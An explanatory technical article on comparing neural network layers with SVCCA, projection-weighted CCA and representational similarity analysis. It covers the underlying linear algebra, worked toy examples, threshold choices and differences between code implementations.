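# SVCCA and representational similarity analysis for comparing the layers of neural networks

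## What is being compared when two layers are compared?

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar two layers of artificial neural networks are. The layers may belong to the same network or to different ones. Both methods compare the layers' responses to the same inputs and produce a score. SVCCA looks for patterns of response that the two layers share, while RSA checks whether inputs that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced SVCCA in the machine learning paper *SVCCA* (2017). RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

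A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers. People choose what the last layer's numbers mean, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", but the numbers in the middle layers have no assigned meaning. Anyone comparing the middle layers of two networks therefore has to line up two lists whose entries have no labels.

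### One table, two readings

When n inputs are run through a network, the outputs of the p neurons in one layer form a table with n rows and p columns, called the activation matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), defines a layer's representation as this matrix. A representation therefore depends on the inputs. The same layer has one representation over photographs of dogs and another over photographs of street signs, and a similarity score computed on the first set may not hold for the second.

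A row is usually one picture in an image classifier and one token (a word or piece of a word in its context) in a language model. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters over every position of an image, so each position can be treated as either an extra row or an extra neuron. Raghu and colleagues treat positions as rows when they compare two versions of the same layer, because the positions then correspond, and as neurons when the layers differ. In both cases, each row must represent the same thing in both matrices, but the columns don't need to correspond.

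Each row of the table gives the position of one input in a space with p dimensions, one per neuron. RSA works from the rows, treating the layer as a cloud of n points. Each column gives one neuron's responses to all n inputs, and Raghu and colleagues build SVCCA on the columns. They treat a neuron as a vector with one entry per input, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. This subspace contains every response pattern that can be made by adding scaled copies of those vectors.

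An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. Layers A and B have two neurons each, and both respond to the same four photographs.

| Photograph | Neuron A1 | Neuron A2 | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| car | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| lorry | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Neuron A1 separates animals from vehicles, and A2 separates the smaller of each pair from the larger. No single neuron in B separates the inputs in either of these ways. But layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees, so all six distances between inputs are the same in both layers. For example, the distance from cat to dog is 2, and the distance from cat to lorry is 2.83.

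A few terms from statistics and linear algebra make this exact. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The Pearson correlation of two neurons a and b measures how closely their activations rise and fall together over the inputs:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations on input i, and ā and b̄ are the means. The value runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either neuron's activations. In the table, each A neuron has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each B neuron, so no pairing is better than any other.

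An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects a cloud of points. It multiplies the activation matrix by a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and preserves every distance and angle between inputs. An invertible linear transformation multiplies by any square matrix A that has an inverse, so it may also stretch, squeeze or shear the cloud. This can change distances, but it loses no information, because multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers the original activations. The next layer can undo the transformation. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, multiplying a layer's activations by A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the network's output unchanged.

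The first principal component of the cloud is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. After each column's mean is subtracted, singular value decomposition finds all the components at once by factoring the matrix as X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal directions, each a weighted mix of neurons. The columns of U show how the inputs score along each direction, up to a scale given by the diagonal entries of S. The square of each diagonal entry is proportional to the variance along its direction.

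### Why neurons do not pair off

The neurons of two layers often cannot all be paired for comparison, because one layer may have 256 neurons and the other 384. Even when the widths are equal, a neuron's position does not identify its counterpart, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's computation unchanged, so neuron 17 in one network has no particular reason to correspond to neuron 17 in another.

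A search can at least solve the problem of reordered neurons. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this early on in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, starting from different random weights. (A network's seed is the number that sets its random starting weights and the order of its training data.) The four networks' accuracies were between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. They then correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and paired the neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron with the one it correlated with most strongly, even if several neurons shared the same match. The second required one-to-one pairs.

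Some neurons had a near-perfect match in the other network, but many had no close match. The share of neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in the first convolutional layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth. One-to-one pairing often produced much weaker matches than pairing each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if other neurons shared that counterpart. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to cover the varieties of human face where another uses five, so one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

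Li and colleagues also predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons within those groups differ. The evidence for this is good in the first two layers. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they said they did not fully understand. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether those layers had learned different things or the fitting had failed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for matching sets, the smallest sets of neurons in two networks that can reproduce each other's responses. According to Kornblith and colleagues,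 even the largest matching sets in intermediate layers were very small.

Similarly, few individual neurons in language models recur across training seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took its best correlation in each of the other models and subtracted the best correlation obtainable after scrambling the other model's layer with a random matrix that is approximately a rotation. The average excess was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model and for 4.16 percent of those in the small model. The neurons that recur seem to matter. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, put their share in the small model at 5.7 percent late in training. They found that switching those neurons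 off changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others, even though the others make up more than nine in ten neurons.

One possible reason two seeds scatter the same information so differently is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give such mixed responses as a main reason researchers have moved away from single neurons as the unit of analysis. If a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, it has to mix them, and different seeds can settle on different mixtures. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how this affects matching between neurons. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to one feature, and its nearest counterpart in another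 mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, the two neurons correlate at 1/√3, about 0.58, although both layers may carry all three features in full. With n features in the mix, the correlation is 1/√n.

One test of the idea used small networks trained to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For the features that two networks trained from different seeds had both learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. Training a further network to separate the mixed features sharply raised the matching scores for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered them for those with 8, where the two seeds had few features in common to begin with. A poor match between neurons is therefore weak evidence that two layers hold different information.

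### Comparing distances instead

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed a way around the problem in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, well before anyone ran these matching experiments. They were addressing a philosophical problem. Paul Churchland had argued that concepts are positions in a network's activation space, with similar concepts close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that one can compare positions in two people's spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. They argued that deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the same problem of sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to solve.

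Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions do not have to match. Their method takes m inputs and measures the distance between each pair of their representations in the first network, which gives m(m − 1)/2 numbers. It does the same in the second network, then correlates the two lists. This doesn't require knowing what any neuron means or having the same number of neurons in both networks.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on tiny networks that sorted light measurements from 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Networks with the same input format but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons had a mean correlation of 0.934 with one another but only 0.232 with the raw inputs, so their agreement did not come simply from copying the input. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks with two very different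 input formats fell to about 0.3, which they attributed to shorter training. The task also made agreement easier to find, because training networks to sort inputs into five groups tends to separate those groups, and that alone makes the networks' distances agree to some extent.

Later work on larger networks supports the general idea. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers from two image networks that differed only in their starting weights. They plotted test images on the first two principal components of one network's layer, coloured each image by its position on the first two components of the other's, and found that the colours stayed in order. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these large components, so the distances also tend to stay similar when the starting weights change, even where single neurons do not.

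### What the comparisons are for

Raghu and colleagues follow training by comparing a layer partway through with the same layer at the end, to see when it settles. Researchers can also compare networks of different designs to find out which layer of a deep network corresponds to which layer of a shallow one, or whether a wider network learns something different. Klabunde and colleagues list further uses, including checking how well a small network has learned to imitate a large one and choosing networks for an ensemble, a group whose answers are pooled.

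A third use is to find out what an inner layer has learned. The common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also notes the concern that a complex probe may work out features that the network never uses. With similarity scores, one can instead train a second model on a simple task whose content is known, such as labelling parts of speech, and measure how closely the complex model's layer resembles a layer of this reference model. This avoids fitting a probe to the complex model's activations, but the conclusion depends on what a high similarity score means.

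### Similar inside, similar outside

These scores measure what Klabunde and colleagues call representational similarity, which concerns the activations of inner layers, whereas functional similarity concerns outputs. Outputs are easier to compare, at least in classification, because "cat" means the same in both networks. Each kind of similarity can occur without the other. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. They could choose the first layer's weights so that the inner representation of a set of items took the shape of an elephant, and the outputs remained correct because the second layer's weights compensated. Two networks can also have identical inner layers and produce different outputs from them.

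Trained language models show a milder version of this. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes from ten seeds each and gave them multiple-choice questions. By the end of training, models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Yet probes for seven linguistic properties did about equally well whatever the seed. Equal probe accuracy is a looser test of similarity than equal distances between inputs, and small models get many questions wrong, which leaves room to disagree. Still, the probe results alone would have suggested more uniform answers.

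The word "functional" has a second sense in this literature. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the task that the other does, so that ideal readouts would do equally well from either. It defines them as representationally similar if they carry the same information about the input. Representational similarity then guarantees functional similarity on every task that the input determines. The two networks may still give different answers, because their answers depend on the readouts that training produced.

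## How does SVCCA turn two layers into one correlation score?

SVCCA measures how much the subspaces spanned by two layers' neurons overlap. The V stands for "vector", though people often write "singular value" instead, as in Ecco's *Analysis*, the documentation for a software library for examining language models. "Vector" is the better word because the method compares the singular vectors and uses the singular values only to determine how many to compare.

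Raghu and colleagues start with two activation matrices, X and Y. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs.
2. Factor each matrix by singular value decomposition, which lists the layer's directions in order of variance.
3. Keep the top directions of each layer until they account for 99 percent of its variance, and drop the rest.
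4. Run canonical correlation analysis (CCA) on the two sets of kept directions, which gives a list of correlations between 0 and 1.
5. Average the list.

### Canonical correlation analysis

The statistician Harold Hotelling published CCA in 1936 as a way to relate two sets of measurements. Applied to layers, it uses a column of weights w, with one weight per neuron, to turn layer X into a single response pattern Xw, and a column v to do the same for layer Y. CCA finds the w and v that give Xw and Yv the highest possible Pearson correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new pattern to be uncorrelated with the patterns already found in its own layer. This continues until the smaller layer has no new patterns left. Layers of 500 and 300 neurons give 300 correlations, provided that no neuron's responses are an exact weighted sum of those of other neurons in its layer.

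The columns have mean zero, so matrix products give covariances directly. With n inputs, let P = XᵀX/n, R = YᵀY/n and T = XᵀY/n. P holds the variances and covariances of the neurons within X, R holds those within Y, and T holds the covariances between the two layers. CCA maximises

ρ = wᵀTv / √( wᵀPw · vᵀRv )

The denominator gets in the way, because it changes with the weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, simplify it by whitening each layer. Whitening X means multiplying it by P^(−1/2), the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. This stretches and squeezes the cloud of inputs until it has a variance of 1 in every direction. In symbols, put w = P^(−1/2)f and v = R^(−1/2)g. The expression becomes

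ρ = fᵀMg / (‖f‖ ‖g‖), where M = P^(−1/2) T R^(−1/2)

A singular value decomposition of M solves this. Its singular values, from largest to smallest, are ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on, and the corresponding singular vectors give f and g. SVCCA therefore uses singular value decomposition first on each layer separately, to rank directions by variance, and then on M, to align the two whitened layers.

A drawback of whitening is that it removes all information about how much a layer's activity varies along each direction, so a direction that accounts for most of the variation counts no more than one that barely varies.

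Kornblith and colleagues give a shorter way to compute the canonical correlations. Let Q₁ be any matrix whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same subspace as the columns of X, and let Q₂ be such a matrix for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. The columns of U from step 2 already have these properties, so after the cut in step 3 only one small matrix product and one decomposition remain. Each correlation is the cosine of an angle between the two subspaces. A value of 1 means that the layers share a direction, and 0 means that the remaining directions are at right angles.

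The final score is the mean

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

where k is the number of directions kept in whichever layer kept fewer. Raghu and colleagues actually write the denominator as the size of the smaller layer, which could mean its number of neurons. But they also describe ρ̄ as the average correlation across aligned directions, and Kornblith and colleagues divide by the number of directions kept. The other reading would give absurd results: two identical layers of 500 neurons, each cut to 20 directions, would score 0.04.

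The average doesn't show how the correlations are distributed. Two layers score 0.5 if half their directions match exactly and the rest are uncorrelated, but also if all their directions correlate at 0.5. It can therefore be useful to look at the individual correlations, or at the pairs of patterns behind them. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) plots such pairs for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two most active neurons of one network have no clear relation to those of the other, but the patterns within each of the top two aligned pairs are almost identical, and they follow the class boundaries. For example, one pair goes negative for class 8, and the other goes positive for classes 2 and 7.

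### Three small layers

The four photographs from the earlier example are enough to work through the whole method by hand. Take three patterns of response to them:

| Photograph | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| car | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| lorry | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Patterns a and b are the old split between animals and vehicles and the old split by size, while c puts the cat with the lorry and the dog with the car. Each pattern has mean zero, and no two of them correlate. Now build three new layers with two neurons each:

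- Layer A has neurons 10a and b.
- Layer B has neurons 10a and c.
- Layer C has neurons a and 10c.

Nearly all the activity in layers A and B follows pattern a, while nearly all the activity in layer C follows pattern c. Most people would want a similarity measure to give A and B a high score and A and C a low one.

CCA alone gives both pairs a score of 0.5. For A and B, the matrices P and R both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and T has 100 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Whitening divides the strong neuron in each layer by 10, so M has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. For A and C, the top left entry of T is only 10, because pattern a is weak in C. Whitening divides this entry by 10 only once, so M and the mean are the same as before.

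The cut in step 3 distinguishes the pair A and B from the pair A and C. In each layer the strong neuron has a variance of 100 and the weak one a variance of 1, so the top direction accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 percent. This is just above the 99 percent threshold, so SVCCA keeps only that direction, which is pattern a in A and B and pattern c in C. It then scores A and B at 1, and A and C at 0.

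### Why the method needs both steps

Raghu and colleagues use an example to argue for removing directions with small singular values before applying CCA. Suppose we compare a layer of 50 directions with two layers of 200 directions each. Both larger layers contain all 50 directions of the small one. In one of them the other 150 directions are noise, and in the other they are useful signals that the small layer lacks. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 in both comparisons. If the noise is weak, this step reduces the noisy layer to 50 directions and leaves the other with all 200.

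The final score still doesn't show this difference, because after the cut each comparison yields 50 correlations of 1, and their mean, ρ̄, is 1 both times. The comparisons differ in the number of directions kept, which isn't part of the score. The cut does change the mean when both layers contain noise. Two layers with 50 directions in common and 150 unrelated noise directions each have a mean CCA correlation of about 0.25, given plenty of inputs. If the cut removes the noise from both, the score rises to 1.

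SVCCA needs CCA as well as singular value decomposition because the decomposition handles each layer separately. Two networks may hold the same patterns at different strengths or in different mixtures, so their top directions need not match. CCA finds the combinations of each layer's directions that correlate most strongly with each other. Raghu and colleagues tested this by taking three of the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, then shuffling, rotating and rescaling them. CCA recovered the original signal.

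SVCCA drops directions with little variance on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own networks, where a layer of 512 neurons supported nearly the same accuracy when restricted to 25 directions chosen by SVCCA. But the assumption is a rule of thumb, and *Introduction*, notebook.community's copy of the tutorial that accompanies the authors' code, warns that it may fail for networks with saturating nonlinear functions, which flatten out when their inputs are large.

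### Ninety-nine percent of what?

The main text of the SVCCA paper sets the cutoff at 99 percent of the variance, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values instead of their squares. Variance is proportional to the squares, so the two rules differ.

The two rules give different answers in the example. Layer A has singular values of 20 and 2. The larger makes up 99.01 percent of the total when the values are squared (400 out of 404), but only 91 percent when they are not (20 out of 22). Under the appendix's rule, every layer keeps both its directions, so SVCCA gives both pairs a score of 0.5, as plain CCA does.

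Weak directions count for more in a plain sum than in a sum of squares, so the appendix's unsquared rule is much less likely to remove noise directions. In the earlier example, the layer has 50 signal directions and 150 noise directions. If each signal direction has a standard deviation of 1, the squared rule removes all the noise only when each noise direction has a standard deviation below about 0.058. For the unsquared rule, the limit is about 0.0034.

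Even with the squared rule, a small change in the layers can change the score sharply. The top direction in layer A exceeds the threshold by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the weak neuron in each layer were 1 percent stronger, the top direction would account for 98.99 percent of the variance, and SVCCA would keep both directions. The score for A and B would then drop from 1 to 0.5, and the score for A and C would rise from 0 to 0.5.

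The cut can also lower the score of layers whose subspaces are identical. Layers B and C contain the same two patterns, a and c, at opposite strengths. Plain CCA scores them at 1, but SVCCA keeps only a from one and only c from the other, so it scores them at 0. Raghu and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in real networks. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately, so plain CCA should score a batch normalisation layer and the layer before it at 1. SVCCA scored such pairs slightly below 1 because the rescaling had changed which directions made up the 99 percent of variance that SVCCA keeps.

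Published code adds further variations. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code for the papers on SVCCA and its successor, implements CCA in its main script and includes SVCCA as a worked example in the tutorial. That example keeps the top 20 directions from each layer, whatever share of the variance they hold. The tutorial also prints a "fraction of variance explained", which it calculates from the unsquared singular values. For one layer of 500 neurons, this figure is 0.51 for the top 20 directions. The true share of the variance must be larger, because variance is proportional to the squared singular values, and squaring gives the largest values more weight.

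Ecco also keeps 20 directions by default and warns that the score is meaningful only if that number is suitable. For the three small layers, keeping one direction would give scores of 1 and 0, and keeping two would give 0.5 and 0.5. Another library has a threshold of 0.99, but Spectre's *Comparator Svcca* shows that it averages only the top five correlations by default. The matching code in Spectre's *Comparator Matcher* drops no directions when two layers have the same number of neurons, so using it to compare one layer across two seeds would run CCA instead of SVCCA.

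Plain CCA scores can mislead in a similar way. By default, the authors' CCA function averages only the largest correlations that together make up 98 percent of the sum of all the correlations. Ecco's CCA function returns this mean, although its documentation describes the result as the average of all the correlations. If Ecco uses the authors' function unchanged, layers A and B would score 1 instead of 0.5, because their correlations are 1 and 0 and the first accounts for the whole sum.

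An SVCCA score means little without the number of directions kept in each layer and the rule that chose them. No setting works everywhere, either. Kornblith and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 on separately trained convolutional networks, and the scores failed to identify which layers corresponded at any of them.

### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the cut with a weighted average. They objected that the plain mean treats every canonical direction as equally important to the layer. When they compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, many correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They interpreted the directions behind those correlations as noise the network did not need.

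PWCCA runs CCA as before and then gives each correlation a weight, according to how much of one layer's activity its direction accounts for. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the canonical patterns found in layer X, each scaled to length 1, and let z₁ to z_p be the columns of X, one for each neuron. The raw weight of pattern i is the sum of the absolute dot products between that pattern and every neuron:

α̃ᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, z₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, z₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, z_p⟩|

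Dividing each raw weight by their total gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The similarity is the weighted sum of all the correlations, α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …. Morcos and colleagues report it as a distance, 1 minus this sum. Rounding errors can leave the computed patterns slightly non-orthogonal, so the researchers make them orthogonal before calculating the weights.

For layers A and B, the canonical patterns in A are a/2 and b/2, because a and b each have length 2. The dot product of a/2 with the neuron 10a is 20, and the dot product of b/2 with the neuron b is 2. Dividing each by their sum, 22, gives weights of 0.91 and 0.09. The correlations are 1 and 0, so their weighted average, the score, is 0.91.

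For layers A and C, the score depends on which layer's weights are used. It is again 0.91 with A's weights, because a, the only pattern the layers share, is the strong one in A, but it is 0.09 with C's weights, because a is the weak one in C. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance.

Linear regression helps explain the asymmetry. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula gives the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression on the other layer can predict. A regression on layer C predicts 99 percent of the variance in A, because C contains pattern a, however faintly, and regression can amplify it. A regression on layer A predicts only 1 percent of the variance in C. Anyone who computed PWCCA only with A's weights would get 0.91 for both B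 and C and miss the difference that SVCCA found.

Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by adding the scores from the two directions. Halving that sum gives 0.91 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C. The R function in RDocumentation's *pwcca* returns a symmetric table of scores, so it also needs a rule for reducing the two directions to one score. A paper that reports a single PWCCA score should state which layer the weights came from.

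Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers whose shared signal was known. They generated between 20 and 199 random signal patterns over 2,000 inputs and filled the rest of the 200-neuron layer with weaker noise. For the second layer, they randomly rotated the same signals and added new noise. As the proportion of signal fell, the plain mean also fell, while the PWCCA score stayed much steadier. SVCCA performed between the two.

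SVCCA may have come second because of its threshold. The noise had a spread of 0.1, against 1 for the signal. If those are standard deviations, noise makes up about 3 percent of the variance in a layer with 50 signal patterns, so a cut that keeps 99 percent of the variance would also keep roughly two thirds of the noise directions. The test's design also suits PWCCA. A low score is correct for two layers that share only 50 of their 200 directions, unless the other 150 don't matter. Morcos and colleagues made the noise weak because research on shrinking networks suggests that weak components are often dispensable. If the unshared directions had been as strong as the shared ones, weighting by strength would have done little to separate them.

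The tutorial compares the options on the second hidden layer, 500 neurons wide, of two networks trained to read handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images. The plain mean of the canonical correlations is 0.41, while SVCCA with 20 directions gives 0.73 and PWCCA gives 0.72. Averaging only the 20 highest canonical correlations gives 0.96, but this method selects directions for how well they correlate, so it gives 0.41 even on random numbers. SVCCA avoids this by choosing its directions before it compares the layers.

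PWCCA has the advantage of not requiring a threshold, though Morcos and colleagues still removed low-variance noise first in at least one experiment. They also considered averaging only the canonical correlations that are larger than chance would produce, using Maurice Bartlett's statistical test to estimate how many there are. They decided against the test because it is slow, since the calculation has to be repeated for each possible number of correlations.

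### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer's output for one image is a stack of grids called channels, each holding one filter's responses at every position. In a typical example from *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, the second part of the tutorial on notebook.community, a layer has 64 channels of 16 by 16 positions for each of 1,000 photographs of house numbers.

To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as an input, which gives an activation matrix with 256,000 rows and 64 columns. Positions act like extra inputs because each one covers a different patch of the image. The matrix has more rows than the comparison needs, and dropping every other row barely changed the correlations.

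Treating positions as data points requires both layers to have grids of the same size with corresponding positions, which different layers often lack. If positions are treated as neurons instead, only the images have to correspond, but the same layer then has 1,000 rows, one per image, and 16,384 columns, one per neuron. With so few images relative to neurons, CCA can find perfect correlations between unrelated layers.

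The two arrangements also allow different matches. CCA has to use the same mixture of channels everywhere in the image when positions are inputs, but when positions are neurons, it can match the top left corner of one layer with the bottom right corner of another. A layer and its mirror image would then get a perfect score.

The tutorial suggests two simpler options for grids of different sizes. One is to average each channel over all its positions, which leaves 1,000 rows and 64 columns. Morcos and colleagues did this when they compared separately trained networks. It takes little computation and needs few inputs, but it discards all information about where in the image a filter responded. The other option is to interpolate the smaller grid up to the size of the larger one, and then treat positions as inputs.

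Counting positions as neurons also takes a lot of computation, because CCA has to compute the inverse square root of a covariance matrix that has about 268 million entries for 16,384 neurons. Raghu and colleagues reduce the work with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The transform amounts to a rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations.

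The Fourier transform changes the form of the covariance matrix. Raghu and colleagues prove that different wave patterns are uncorrelated if the data include every shifted copy of every image, with whatever slides off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, and the network's filters wrap around the edges in the same way. In the tutorial's case, the matrix would then break up into 256 separate blocks of 64 by 64, with zeros everywhere else, and CCA could process the blocks one at a time. They roughly estimate that this reduces the matrix computation for n-by-n grids by a factor of n³, or about 4,000 for a 16-by-16 grid.

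Real photograph collections do not contain every shifted copy of each image. Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that the wave patterns were nearly uncorrelated even without the shifted copies. This made the method practical for networks of that size, although their later tutorial recommends pooling, interpolation or treating positions as inputs because these are easier.

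## How does representational similarity analysis compare layers without matching neurons?

SVCCA handles unmatched neurons by fitting a weighted mix of them in each layer. RSA requires no fitting because it measures the distances between a layer's responses to different inputs. Both layers receive the same inputs, so these distances can be compared without matching neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* as a way to connect three branches of neuroscience: recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models.

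These branches have no units in common. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. Electrodes record single cells, and a computational model has artificial units. Nobody knows which unit corresponds to which voxel, and there may be no correct match. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) thinks an exact neuron-to-neuron mapping is unlikely even between the same brain region in two members of one species.

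One solution is to predict each voxel from a weighted sum of the model's units, but fitting the weights generally requires a separate set of recordings. The alternative, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) call the "representational dissimilarity trick" in *Representational geometry*, is to compare tables of distances between stimuli. If two tables cover the same stimuli, their entries correspond, whatever kind of measurement produced them, so researchers can correlate the tables directly.

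Laakso and Cottrell had already done this with small neural networks, and Kriegeskorte lists their work among RSA's forerunners, along with older research on similarity in mathematical psychology. He also describes an early result from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Distances between the responses to different images, measured with fMRI in humans and single-cell recordings in monkeys, correlated between the two species. Several computational models of vision fitted these distances poorly. The human region seemed to separate human faces better, while the monkey region seemed to separate monkey and ape faces better.

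### From activations to a score

RSA starts with n inputs that both networks can process. Let xᵢ be row i of the first layer's activation matrix, which holds the layer's response to input i. The distance between every pair of rows goes into an n-by-n table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM):

Dᵢⱼ = d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is a measure of distance, such as the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The second layer gives another n-by-n table, E, however many neurons it has. Each table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal contain all the information. The score is the correlation between these entries in the two tables. With Pearson correlation, it is

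s = Σ(Dᵢⱼ − D̄)(Eᵢⱼ − Ē) / √( Σ(Dᵢⱼ − D̄)² · Σ(Eᵢⱼ − Ē)² )

where the sums run over all pairs with i < j, and D̄ and Ē are the means of those entries. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA in terms of an inner function, which compares inputs within a layer, and an outer function, which compares the two resulting tables. Users have to choose both.

Convolutional layers need no special treatment, because each image's activations can be flattened into one long row. The 1,000 images in the tutorial give 499,500 pairwise distances, far fewer numbers than the covariance matrix that CCA would need. The number of distances depends only on the number of images, so the other layer's grid can be any size.

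### The three small layers again

The layers A, B and C from the SVCCA example show how much the choice of correlation can matter. Layer A has neurons 10a and b, layer B has 10a and c, and layer C has a and 10c. Their Euclidean distances are:

| Pair of photographs | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| cat and car | 20 | 20.10 | 20.10 |
| cat and lorry | 20.10 | 20 | 2 |
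| dog and car | 20.10 | 20 | 2 |
| dog and lorry | 20 | 20.10 | 20.10 |
| car and lorry | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The Pearson correlation between layers A and B is 1.00 to two decimal places. In both layers the two animals are close together, as are the two vehicles, and every animal is far from every vehicle. The layers differ only in which of the far pairs are 20 apart and which are 20.10 apart. This difference comes from the weak neurons and is tiny compared with the gap between 2 and 20.

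Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank before correlating, and tied distances share the average of their ranks. In each layer, the two shortest distances get rank 1.5, the two middle ones 3.5 and the two longest 5.5. The step from 20 to 20.10 now counts as much as the step from 2 to 20, so the weak neurons strongly affect the score, which falls to 0.5 for A and B.

For A and C, both correlations are −0.5. A negative RSA score means that inputs close together in one layer tend to be far apart in the other. Here, the pairs closest in A are far apart in C, and the pairs closest in C are the farthest apart in A. SVCCA gives these layers a score of 0, the lowest it can give.

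The two correlations differ most for B and C, which contain the same two patterns at opposite strengths. The Pearson correlation is −0.49, because different pairs are close together in each layer. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, the same as for A and B, because the same pairs are farthest apart in both B and C, even if only by a tenth of a unit.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, generally recommend rank correlations. They are reluctant to assume that distances in a model and in fMRI data are linearly related, since the scanner may distort the distances. This concern matters less for artificial networks, whose activations are known exactly. Rank correlations still have the advantage of giving the same score for Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances, which Pearson correlation does not. But ranking can also turn trivial differences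 into large ones, as with A and B. If the two correlations differ widely, plotting one layer's distances against the other's can show why.

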